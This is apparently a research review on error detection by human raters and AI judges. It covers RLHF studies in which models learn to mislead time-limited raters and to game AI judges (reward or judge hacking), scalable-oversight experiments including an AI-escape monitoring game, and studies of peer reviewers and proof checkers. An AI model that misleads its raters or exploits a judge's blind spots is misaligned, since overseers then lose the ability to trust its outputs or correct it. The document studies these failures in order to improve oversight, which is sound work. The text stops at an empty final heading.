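Misses do more damage than false alarms. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) explains that a false alarm mainly slows learning, while a miss rewards the wrong behaviour. But isolated misses do little harm beyond the question where they occur. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or abstain, with AI judges providing the reward. Judges approved wrong answers from the models they had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did on the training questions, but only 3 points more often on new ones. Habits that applied to a whole category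 of question, or to the form of an answer, carried over to new questions. A tired rater's random slips should therefore matter much less than a tendency to trust long answers.

### An experiment with human raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people caught models' errors before and after this kind of training. The study used two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters and now several generations old. One answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answer. The other wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

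Thirty-five freelancers, all native English speakers, rated the answers. They had the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), but only three minutes per question, far too little time to read a whole passage. Ten students with Python experience rated the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run the code on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and no rater knew which version of the model had produced an output.

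The training rewards were computed automatically rather than given by these raters. For the questions, one reward model was trained on people's earlier verdicts on answers with arguments, and a more general one was trained on preferences between chatbot responses on the public site Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward was passing the two easiest tests for each problem. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because raters in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. A model can exploit a reward model's quirks without fooling anyone, so the human ratings separately tested whether people were fooled.

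| | Rater error before | Rater error after | Misses before | Misses after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The paper counts misses, which it calls "false positives", only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the rise. The share of outputs that raters approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, though the models' correctness barely changed. The trained models' wrong answers came with more coherent arguments, and their faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the raters' own tests.

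The raters worked at least as hard on the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setting, so a few gullible people did not cause the result.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had people rate them on 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and misses rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the problem came from the imperfect rewards rather than from training in general. But on the reading questions, part of the difference came from unconvincing explanations, which led raters to answer "not sure". The study counted "not sure" as disagreeing with the model, which lowered the number of misses.

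The paper acknowledges that it covers only two kinds of task and did not compare raters of different skill, so it can't show whether better raters would have resisted the change or merely started from a higher point.

### Below chance at a fixed difficulty

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance only if about half the answers were right, because a rater who guesses is then wrong half the time, however often they approve. The model's accuracy on the questions was close to 50%, so the raters must have rejected correct answers more often than wrong ones. They caught about 35% of wrong answers, so they must have rejected about 52% of correct ones. These figures are rough because the miss rate comes from a subset of the questions.

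"Not sure" counted as a rejection, so some of those false alarms came from raters who were undecided about a correct answer. The margin is also modest. With one rating for each of the 250 questions, the standard error would be about 3 percentage points, and the study's sample reweighting would increase it. The result is good evidence that people can fall below chance on optimised outputs, but it comes from one reward model, and raters ended up at about chance with the other.

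Only about a third of the programs were correct, so rejecting every program would have given an error rate of about a third, lower than the raters' 45.7%. The raters may still have had some ability to detect errors, because the same rough calculation gives a detection rate of 52% and a false alarm rate of about 42%.

The study used the same questions before and after training, so its results don't show error detection collapsing as tasks get harder. It measured one point on each of two curves, and the second curve is lower. In the psychometric function, a shift in the threshold alone could not have taken raters below 50%, so the level to which performance falls (γ) must have dropped too. With only one point per curve, we can't tell whether the slope also changed.

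If difficulty means how hard an error is to detect, the change can be described as a move along a single curve, but that curve would have to pass chance level to reach 58.5% error.

### Was the training realistic?

The main criticism, from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, is that major bugs made the training setup unrealistic. On the reading questions, the reward models never received the passage, so they could not reward correctness. The model being trained received only the beginning of the passage, which GPT-4o classified as too little to determine the answer for 86–88% of questions. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

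Chandna and colleagues reran the reading experiment with the general reward model and reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then switched to a newer model, gave it and the reward model the whole passage, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

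Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws were deliberate, because real raters also lack the time to check long passages. Many raters do lack that time, but this doesn't explain why the model in training should lack the passage too. The paper also presents its method as a standard pipeline and does not mention the missing text. The criticism seriously weakens the paper's claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading.

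Chandna and colleagues' work casts less doubt on the human measurements, because they did not repeat the study with people. They also did not rerun the task-specific reward model that led to the 58.5% error rate, though it had the same flaw. They tested for exploitation by checking whether accuracy fell as the reward rose. This test could miss exploitation by a model that was already guessing, since its arguments could become more persuasive with little drop in accuracy. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but question how often ordinary training produces misleading behaviour.

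A question that is too hard for the model has much the same effect as the bug. A model that cannot work out the answer, like one that cannot see the passage, can win approval only by being convincing. The experiment is probably more informative about such questions than about RLHF in general.

### Other experiments

Little of the other evidence comes from human raters. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) trained a model to write convincing but wrong solutions to mathematics problems. As training went on, contractors working under a time limit judged those solutions less accurately. *RLHS* (2025) found that satisfaction ratings rose steadily during training while the model's real usefulness fell sharply. Basing feedback on what happened after the model gave advice, instead of on first impressions, largely fixed this.

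Most newer studies use a fixed AI judge, which lets researchers track misses throughout training. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a model on its own verdicts about school mathematics problems, suppressing its reasoning to keep accuracy low. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. The original judge's misses rose from 65% to 91%, while its false alarms stayed at about 4%. Its d′ fell from 1.4 to about 0.5, which is still above chance. A control trained on true answers showed no such inflation.

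In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) found the same shift in twelve model–judge pairings, all tested on one set of problems. Miss rates began at 16–56% and ended at 47–99%, but accuracy rose by no more than 4 percentage points in any pairing. Training on true answers raised the larger model's accuracy by about 5 points but did not detectably help the smaller one, so the judges do not fully explain the lack of progress. Miss rates rose halfway from their starting level to 100% in about 20 training steps with the weakest judges and in 90 or more with the strongest. Detection can therefore collapse quickly during training even when the problems get no harder.

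In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to win approval from a weaker judge. The judge's verdicts agreed less and less with the truth, and accuracy declined after an early peak. When a critic argued against the model's solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. This worked only when the critic had a word limit, because without one it learned to win by writing at length.

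### Where the pressure is greatest

Zhou gives an exact formula for how far approval exceeds accuracy:

approval − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × miss rate − accuracy × false alarm rate

The gap cannot exceed the share of outputs that are wrong. It reached 74 percentage points when Zhou's model was right 21% of the time, but only 9 points when the model could reason step by step and was right 84% of the time.

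Hard problems also strengthen the incentive. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, compared twelve pairs of training runs in which the two runs differed only in problem difficulty. The model learned to exploit its judge on the hard problems in seven pairs, and never on the easy ones. Their training method compares several attempts at the same problem. On a hard problem, an incorrect attempt may be the only one the judge approves, so the method reinforces it strongly.

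If human raters' misses respond in the same way, training the model would reduce error detection much more on hard tasks than on easy ones. For example, if raters caught 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of ordinary errors at four increasing levels of difficulty before training, they might catch 80%, 65%, 25% and 5% afterward, turning a gradual decline into a collapse. Testing this would require people to rate the model at several levels of difficulty, both before and after training. Wen and colleagues collected ratings before and after training but did not report their results by difficulty.

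## Studies of human checkers outside AI

Mathematicians, journal editors and auditors relied on human checkers long before anyone rated AI outputs. Some researchers have given novices and experts the same material, and others have put different kinds of errors into one document. The writers of this material were not trained to win the checkers' approval, so the studies measure error detection without the effects of such training.

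### Students judging proofs

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight American undergraduates a few weeks into a course on writing proofs. Each student judged four short arguments, written by earlier students, for the theorem that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n. The researchers judged that only one of the four proved it. Students could answer "unsure" at first, but had to decide after rereading all four.

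Of the students' 32 initial judgements, 15 were correct. Selden and Selden remark that guessing would probably have done about as well, and later papers repeat this. But the results look different when the flawed arguments are counted separately from the valid one.

| | Rejected | Accepted | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed arguments, first judgement | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Flawed arguments, final judgement | 18 | 6 | 0 |
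| Valid argument, first judgement | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Valid argument, final judgement | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The students missed many errors, but they seem to have had some ability to tell valid arguments from flawed ones. If they had been guessing, they would have rejected the valid argument as often as the flawed ones, but nobody rejected it at either point. Eight judgements of a single valid argument are too few to measure that ability.

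Accuracy rose to 81% by the end of the interview. Guessing on the nine "unsure" answers would have raised it only to about 61%. The interviewer, who also taught the course, kept questioning the students and encouraging them to think again, without revealing which arguments were right. The students evidently knew enough to find more errors than they found on a first reading, so a study that allowed only one reading would have underestimated their competence.

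The eight students mostly noticed local errors, such as one letter standing for two different numbers, and were worse at noticing faults in an argument's structure. One argument assumes that n² is a multiple of 3 and then writes n = 3m, which is what it has to prove. Only two students rejected it at first, although seven did in the end. One student said she "liked it" and could follow it better than the other arguments.

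Another student first called that argument a proof. She answered several of the interviewer's questions, fell silent for 30 seconds, thumped her pencil on the desk and said she no longer thought it was one. Her change of mind resembles the way people report suddenly noticing the single difference between two pictures. But this is one case, and the questions may have been preparing her for the change.

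Readers can correctly reject an argument without finding its error. Weber (2008) describes an earlier study in which six of 13 undergraduates rejected a flawed proof in real analysis, but only two did so for a legitimate mathematical reason. The detection rate was therefore 46% by verdict and 15% by explanation. A developer who collects only raters' verdicts would record the higher figure.

### Novices and experts on the same arguments

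In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Inglis and Alcock gave the same four arguments and two new ones to 18 first-year undergraduates and 12 research mathematicians at Loughborough University. Three of the six arguments contained clear mistakes. The researchers considered the validity of the other three debatable, so they didn't score anyone's answers as right or wrong.

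| Argument | Mathematicians who rejected it | Undergraduates who rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Divisibility by 3, with muddled cases | 12 of 12 | 9 of 18 |
| Divisibility by 3, assuming the conclusion | 12 of 12 | 7 of 18 |
| Infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 1 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 18 |
| Three disputable arguments combined | 18 of 36 | 28 of 54 |

The undergraduates rejected 48% of the clearly flawed arguments and 52% of the disputable ones, about what guessing would produce. The mathematicians rejected every clearly flawed argument. This is the widest gap between novices and experts in any of these studies, but it doesn't show whether detection declines gradually or collapses, because several years of training separate the two groups and detection could have risen steadily or suddenly during that time. The arguments were also short and elementary, so the mathematicians' perfect score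 applies to work well within their competence.

The argument about primes fails because one line contains the false claim that every number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves a remainder of 1. The number 9 is a counterexample, because its only prime factor is 3. Testing a few small numbers is enough to find the error, yet eight of the 18 undergraduates accepted the argument.

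The mathematicians and undergraduates didn't differ significantly in total reading time, so extra time doesn't explain the mathematicians' advantage. Inglis and Alcock tracked participants' eye movements and found that the undergraduates spent 55% of their time on formulae, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. The mathematicians also looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often. Inglis and Alcock interpret this as a search for the unstated reason why one line follows from another, which is where a proof can go wrong without any line looking odd.

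Telling people to check a text may do little to change how they read it. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, asked experts and novices to read one proof to understand it and another to judge whether it was valid. Their eye movements differed negligibly between the two tasks.

### When experts disagree about what is wrong

The 12 mathematicians split 7–5, 5–7 and 6–6 on the three disputable arguments, two of which came from Selden and Selden's earlier study. Five rejected the only argument that Selden and Selden had counted as valid, and five accepted one that they had counted as flawed. Without those two arguments, the eight undergraduates in the earlier study still improved, rejecting clearly flawed arguments in six of 16 judgments at first and 12 of 16 at the end. However, no undisputed valid argument remains for measuring false alarms.

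Some of the mathematicians may have missed errors that others saw, or they may have had different standards for what a proof can leave out. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) tested this with a larger group in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*. They asked 109 mathematicians to judge one argument in undergraduate calculus, and again found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. All who accepted it were then shown an objection that other mathematicians had raised, and they usually kept their verdict. People who had overlooked an error should have changed their minds, so different standards are the better explanation here.

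*On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof* (Weber and Czocher, 2019) asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians largely agreed about typical proofs. They disagreed about a visual argument and one that relied on a computer, and knew that colleagues might not share their judgement.

If harder work is also less conventional, experts will disagree more about it even when none of them has missed anything. A researcher who scores them against a single answer key will record this disagreement as a decline in error detection. Showing people the alleged error afterwards, as Inglis and colleagues did, is a simple way to find out whether they missed it or don't consider it an error.

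### Planted errors in peer review

Journal reviewers resemble working AI raters more than students do, because they check long documents on subjects they know. In a trial described in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* and published in 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper that a medical journal had already accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 returned reports. The median reviewer commented on two of the eight, and nobody commented on more than five. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference.

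If every reviewer had a 25% chance of finding each weakness, independently of the others, about 10% of reviewers would find none and about one of the 221 would find six or more. The share who found none was actually 16%. This suggests that there were somewhat more weak or hurried reviewers than chance would produce, but no group that caught nearly everything.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect?*, report a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Over the course of the study, each reviewer received the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the major errors, or 29% to 33%, so severity alone did not make these errors easy to find. "Major" describes how much an error matters, so comparing major errors with minor ones would not show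 how detection changes with difficulty unless the researchers also knew how hard each error was to find.

Reviewers found biased randomisation most often and were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper identified the biased randomisation, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Noticing a serious error is itself a reason to reject, so this doesn't prove that the rejecting reviewers were better at finding errors in general.

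Training peer reviewers helped them find only slightly more errors. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) reviewed ten trials, one of which measured error detection. In that trial, trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. The review rates the certainty of this result as low. According to the peer-review website ReimagineReview, the benefit in the *BMJ* training trial had disappeared six months later. Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection but didn't change how long they took, so it may have shifted their criterion rather than improved their sensitivity.

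Whether checkers notice an error also depends on the conclusion it supports. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment by Emerson and colleagues with 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals. Each reviewer read one of two versions of a trial report, which differed only in whether the treatment had worked. Reviewers found more errors in the version that reported no difference, and rated the identical methods higher in the positive version. A welcome result seems to have made them less inclined to look for faults or to report them.

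### Reviewers with and without a checklist

The main thing missing from these trials is data on false alarms, which Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) provided in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*. They assessed 119 reports of medical trials on nine points, such as whether the report explained how patients were assigned to treatments and whether the trial's main outcome had changed since it was registered. Pairs of experienced reviewers of medical evidence supplied the reference answers. The study compared the journals' own peer review, which averaged 2.5 reviewers per paper, with a single junior researcher who had never reviewed a trial, had completed a short online course and worked through a checklist.

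| | Inadequate points flagged | Adequate points flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual peer review | 80 of 421 (19%) | 131 of 650 (20%) | 0.0 |
| Junior researcher with checklist | 352 of 421 (84%) | 241 of 650 (37%) | 1.3 |

The d′ values are calculated from the published counts. On these nine points, ordinary peer review performed at chance. It classified 56% of points correctly, whereas a reviewer who never flagged anything would have scored 61%. The junior researchers scored 71%.

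Lack of competence can't explain the reviewers' d′ of zero, although such a score would normally suggest it, because a beginner with a checklist did so much better. Nobody had asked the journals' reviewers to go through these points, and some may have noticed a gap without thinking it worth mentioning, so the comparison measures what the review process delivered. The errors people catch depend on what they set out to look for, and a task can appear to exceed their competence when they just weren't looking for those errors.

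The checklist worked much better for some points than for others.

| Point checked by junior researchers | Inadequate reports flagged | Adequate reports flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | 89% | 5% | 2.9 |
| Method of randomisation | 76% | 15% | 1.8 |
| Blinding | 57% | 24% | 0.9 |
| Flow of participants | 92% | 79% | 0.6 |
| Harms | 97% | 92% | 0.5 |

Harms had the highest detection rate but the lowest sensitivity, because the junior researchers flagged almost every paper. This was partly because a point was inadequate under the checklist if any detail was missing, while the reference reviewers judged it inadequate only if the gap would hinder later use of the trial.

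On harms, the journals' own reviewers flagged 10% of the inadequate reports and 25% of the adequate ones, which is below chance. Reviewers may find more to comment on in a full account of side effects than in a sparse one. With nine points tested, one such result could also be an accident, but it illustrates how detection can fall below chance without any deception when thorough work gives reviewers more to criticize.

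### Spreadsheets and code

In Raymond Panko's *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), 60 students inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups found 83%.

Three people who each had an independent 63% chance of finding each error would together find about 95% of the errors. The groups' shortfall suggests that some errors were harder to find than others, so people tended to miss the same ones. Groups may also have rejected some correct findings during discussion.

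In *Object-Oriented Inspection in the Face of Delocalisation*, Dunsmore, Roper and Wood (2000) examined the defects that code inspectors had most trouble finding. Many were "delocalised", meaning that the information needed to recognise them was scattered through the software. Each part looked correct by itself, but the parts did not fit together correctly. Modern programming styles make such defects more likely because they divide a program into many small pieces that call each other.

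The same thing happened with the proofs, where students caught a misused letter but not an argument that assumed its own conclusion. In both cases, someone who checks one line at a time can't see the error. Dunsmore and colleagues worked backwards from the defects that people had missed, so their study identifies a cause of difficulty but doesn't measure whether detection declines gradually or collapses as the relevant pieces get farther apart.

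### The Moses illusion

People can also miss an error that contradicts something they know. Erickson and Mattson (1981), in *From Words to Meaning*, asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew the ark was Noah's. When the question named Nixon instead of Moses, people noticed the mistake.

Researchers usually test afterwards whether each participant knows the fact and exclude those who don't, so ignorance can't explain the misses. The error is also plainly visible in a single short sentence. In *Moses Beats Adam* (1990), van Oostendorp and de Mul found that people were more likely to miss a wrong name when it was closely related to the correct one. Reder and Kusbit (1991) explain this by partial matching, in which readers compare a sentence only loosely with what they remember and accept it when enough of it fits. For example, Moses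 and Noah are both old men from the Bible with stories about water.

Expertise reduces the Moses illusion but doesn't remove it. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise Effects in the Moses Illusion*, gave graduate students in biology and history questions from both subjects and told them to watch for errors. One question asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil, although they were actually searching for gold. The students missed fewer errors in their own field than in the other, but still missed some, even when the wrong word was bold and underlined.

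Moses errors become more common as the wrong statement gets closer to the truth, which complicates the psychometric function because it has a constant lapse rate. A rater's detection rate can therefore fall a long way even when the questions are no harder and the rater knows the answers. In an experiment that graded questions by the knowledge they require, these misses would appear among the easy questions, where a researcher would probably attribute them to carelessness.

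When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, a reader either notices that it should be Noah or doesn't. The share of readers who notice rises as the substitute becomes less like Noah. Most experiments compare only close and distant substitutes, so they show that detection rises but not whether it rises gradually.

### From human errors to AI text

None of these studies shows a sudden collapse in error detection. Journal reviewers' scores vary by degrees between people and between errors, but they could vary this way even if detection of each error were all-or-none.

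The findings about which errors people miss probably apply to AI text better than the detection rates do. Human mistakes often occur together. A student who misunderstands a proof may also misuse a symbol or leave a sentence unfinished, and this may make readers suspicious even if they can't follow the logic. Current AI models seldom make these local errors, which novices catch best, so the errors that remain in their text would be mostly structural. Training people to find structural errors is difficult. In *Student Ability to Identify Errors in Texts*, university students who took a one-semester writing course got better at finding local problems in sample texts and raised far fewer false alarms, but they did not get better at finding problems with the text as a whole.

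Language models learn to produce words that fit their context, so when a model gets a name wrong, the error is more likely to be a plausible substitute, such as Moses for Noah, than an obvious mistake, such as Nixon for Noah. Checking only whether a name roughly fits is therefore a poor way to catch these errors. Experts who skim answers in their own field would then miss errors that they could have corrected instantly if asked the question directly.

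However, people who rate AI output may do better than journal reviewers, who are usually unpaid and have to judge a paper's importance and originality as well as its methods. A developer can pay raters to look for one kind of error at a time, and the results of the junior researchers with a checklist show how much that can help. But a checklist only helps with errors that someone has thought to include.

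## Experiments with weaker AI models in place of people

Tracing a full detection curve requires raters at many levels of skill and work at many levels of difficulty. This is very expensive with people but fairly cheap with AI models. In these experiments, a weaker model takes the place of the human rater and checks a stronger model's work. Dozens of models of different strengths are available, so researchers can vary the gap in ability between checker and author over many steps, which human studies rarely do.

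### Elo scores for overseers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used 14 models to study how success at oversight depends on the gap in ability between an overseer and its opponent. They set up four games in which the opponent tries to deceive or evade the overseer. In one, the overseer reads a debate and picks the right answer. In another, the opponent hides a flaw in a working program and the overseer checks the code. The other two were a party game about finding a hidden opponent and a simulated scenario in which an AI system tries to escape its monitors. Almost every model played both roles against all the others.

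Engels and colleagues turned the win rates into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Each model has one score as an overseer (E_G) and another as an opponent (E_H), which together predict how often the overseer wins:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

The overseer has a 50% chance of success when the scores are equal, 24% when it is 200 points behind, and 9% when it is 400 points behind.

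As a measure of general capability, g, they took each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better. Their hypothesis is that a model's score in a game depends on g as follows:

E(g) = E₁ + α[ReLU(g − g₁) − ReLU(g − g₂)]

Engels and colleagues call this function a "double ReLU", where ReLU(x) equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Below g₁, the model is too weak to play properly and its score stays at E₁. Between g₁ and g₂, the score rises by α points for each additional point of general capability. Above g₂, the model has mastered the game and its score levels off.

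The straight middle section becomes an S-curve when Elo scores are converted to success rates, because the formula for winning is a logistic curve. Suppose an overseer's score is 800 up to a general rating of 1,100, rises by three points per point until 1,300, and then stays at 1,400. Against an opponent with a score of 1,100, its success rate would be:

| General rating | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,150 | 1,200 | 1,250 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
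|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer wins | 15% | 15% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 85% | 85% |

This change is gradual, but the same formula can also produce a sudden one. If α were 30, success would rise from 15% to 85% within 20 points. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with oversight failing either gradually or suddenly, depending on the measured slope.

The flat sections serve the same purpose as the guess rate and lapse rate in the psychometric function. The Elo formula has no guess rate, so it predicts that a far weaker overseer will almost never win. But in a debate with two possible answers, a judge who guesses wins half the time. A flat section at the bottom of a debate curve could therefore just mean that the weakest judges are guessing.

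### Debate and code checking

In debate, the overseer's score rose with general capability while the debaters' score stayed flat. This makes sense, because stronger debaters argue better for both the right and the wrong answer. The pattern held on three of four sets of 20 questions, and on the fourth neither score changed much.

Code checking showed the reverse pattern. The opponent's score rose steeply with capability and the overseer's hardly rose, although the overseers started well ahead. This doesn't show that flaws become harder to detect as their authors get stronger. A hidden flaw counted only if the program still passed its usual tests and gave a wrong output on an input the opponent had chosen. Stronger models met both conditions more often, but the flaws that met them were no more likely to escape detection when a stronger model had written them. The game also had no penalty for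 flagging clean code, so an overseer that flagged every program would have won every time.

The evidence for the flat sections comes mainly from a toy game. Players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Each model wrote a program to play the game. Scores were about equally low among the weakest models, rose with capability, and levelled off once models found the winning strategy of bringing the total to 6, 11 and 16.

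For the four oversight games, Engels and colleagues compared a straight line with curves that were flat at the bottom, at the top or at both ends. They chose the best fit after penalizing each extra parameter. Scores in the party game rose roughly in a straight line, which is evidence against flat sections within the range tested. But the models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377. If α is 1 and the opponent's score is fixed, the success rate falls from 90% to 10% over 763 points, so a flat section or a sudden drop could easily lie outside the tested range. Each overseer's score is also an average over many tasks, which can hide a sudden failure on individual tasks just as averaging over people can.

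### Harder problems and stronger authors

*Variation in Verification* had 15 models check each other's answers and varied the difficulty of the problem separately from the strength of the model that wrote the answer. It measured difficulty by how often the 15 models solved each problem. As problems got harder, checkers accepted fewer correct solutions, but the share of errors they caught showed no consistent trend. Accuracy could therefore fall with difficulty even when checkers caught the same share of errors.

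The reason seems to be that checkers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. When their own answer was wrong, they rejected correct solutions. In 39% of the false alarms that the researchers analysed on hard problems, the checker had made a mistake in its own solution. Unlike the other checkers, two models that reasoned longer before giving a verdict caught fewer errors on harder problems.

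The author's strength had a much clearer effect on detection. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68% of the errors in mathematics solutions by a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all checkers caught a smaller share of stronger authors' errors, in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Checkers also accepted almost all the strongest authors' correct solutions, so a detection rate of 17% can still be better than chance.

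This seems to contradict the code-checking game, where flaws from stronger models were no harder to spot, but the errors had different origins. In the game, models deliberately added flaws to correct programs, while in *Variation in Verification* they made mistakes while trying to solve the problem. A strong model's unintended mistakes tend to occur in otherwise consistent arguments. A study that uses only planted errors could therefore miss the decline in detection as AI systems improve.

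The benefit of a better checker also depends on how hard the problem is. On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of correct solutions accepted) rose steadily with the checker's ability to solve such problems. On hard mathematics problems, it levelled off at about 65%. On easy problems, it rose steadily at first, then jumped among checkers that solved more than about 90% of them.

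The scale may make that jump look more sudden than it is. No model can solve more than 100% of the problems, so near that limit, large differences in ability appear as differences of only a few percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all the easiest mathematics problems, but their balanced accuracy differed by about 10 points.

Checkers fell below chance on hard reasoning questions with three or four options. Suppose a question has three options and the checker always settles on the same wrong one. It will reject every correct answer and accept half of the wrong ones, because half of them match its own, so its balanced accuracy will be 25%. With ten options it would be 44%, and with open-ended answers close to 50%. A checker that picked among the three options at random would score 50%, so the below-chance scores come from a consistent misconception rather than mere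 ignorance. A person who works out an answer and compares it with the model's could fail in the same way, even if nobody is trying to deceive them.

### Weak judges of strong debaters

Other experiments test whether a weak checker can do better with help. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had Gemini Pro 1.5 argue for answers on nine tasks, and used four models of equal or lower strength as judges. In debate, two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 argued for opposite answers. In "consultancy", one copy argued for an answer that was wrong half the time, and the judge could question that copy.

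Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every task. Compared with answering alone, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, when the debaters could quote from an article that the judge could not see. When everyone had the same information, Gemma 7B did better alone, GPT-3.5 did better with debate, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference. Stronger debaters raised judges' accuracy only slightly. When consultants chose which answer to defend, judges found them about equally convincing whether they were right or wrong.

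Gemma 7B's results are consistent with a flat region of incompetence, in which a judge is too weak to use the help. There are other hints of such a region. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), six of seven judges ranked four debaters in the same order, while the weakest, Mistral 7B, could not distinguish between them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), weak consultants swayed a small judge as much as strong ones did. But these failures may have little to do with how difficult the questions were. Mistral 7B seems to have had trouble with long transcripts and with following instructions, which would be unusual for a human rater.

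The form of the help also matters. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two advisers resolve their disagreements step by step instead of debating. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average but lowered the accuracy of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. If a different format can help the weakest judge most, the point at which help stops working depends partly on the format.

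In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate works. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic cut the judge's miss rate by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in false alarms. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added nothing.

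In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also did less of their own checking. One judge verified the solution in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. The two problems occurred together, so the five pairings can't show which mattered more. The drop in checking resembles the way people defer to a model when they doubt their own knowledge.

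### Checking mathematical proofs

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared how well two leading models of the time and four smaller ones checked AI-written proofs of math olympiad problems. Human experts had already graded the proofs. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a small difference considering how much larger the leading models are. Nearly all of the difference came from misses, with the smaller models' miss rate 13.3 percentage points higher on average, while the mean difference in false alarm rates was only 1.1 points.

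The smaller models missed errors in two typical ways. Sometimes they repeated the faulty step and approved it. At other times they noticed a gap, filled it with their own argument, and accepted the proof as though the author had included that argument. Human experts could easily make the second mistake too, since a reader who knows the subject well may fill in a missing step without noticing.

To test whether the smaller models lacked the ability to find these errors, Naik and colleagues searched for better instructions. They arrived at 12 sets, each with a different way to examine the proof. In one, the checker had to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was not trivial. One of the smaller models found 108 of 140 errors with the strictest set alone, and all but a few across all 12 sets. The search used those same 140 errors, so the result probably overstates how well the instructions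 would work on others. Some of the instructions also caused false alarms on up to 37% of correct proofs.

They then built a more balanced version, in which a proof passed if at least eight of 12 checks approved it. On three collections of proofs, this raised the smaller models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points. As with the junior peer reviewers who used a checklist, much of what looked like a lack of competence came from checking in the wrong way. A detection curve measured with one set of instructions may therefore underestimate the limit of a checker's competence.

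Instructions could also make a strong model look weak. A prompt requiring strict step-by-step checking led GPT-5.2 to reject correct proofs, which cut its balanced accuracy by 27.3 points. All the problems were at olympiad level, so the study doesn't show how the gap between large and small models changes with difficulty.

### Experts and models on the same errors

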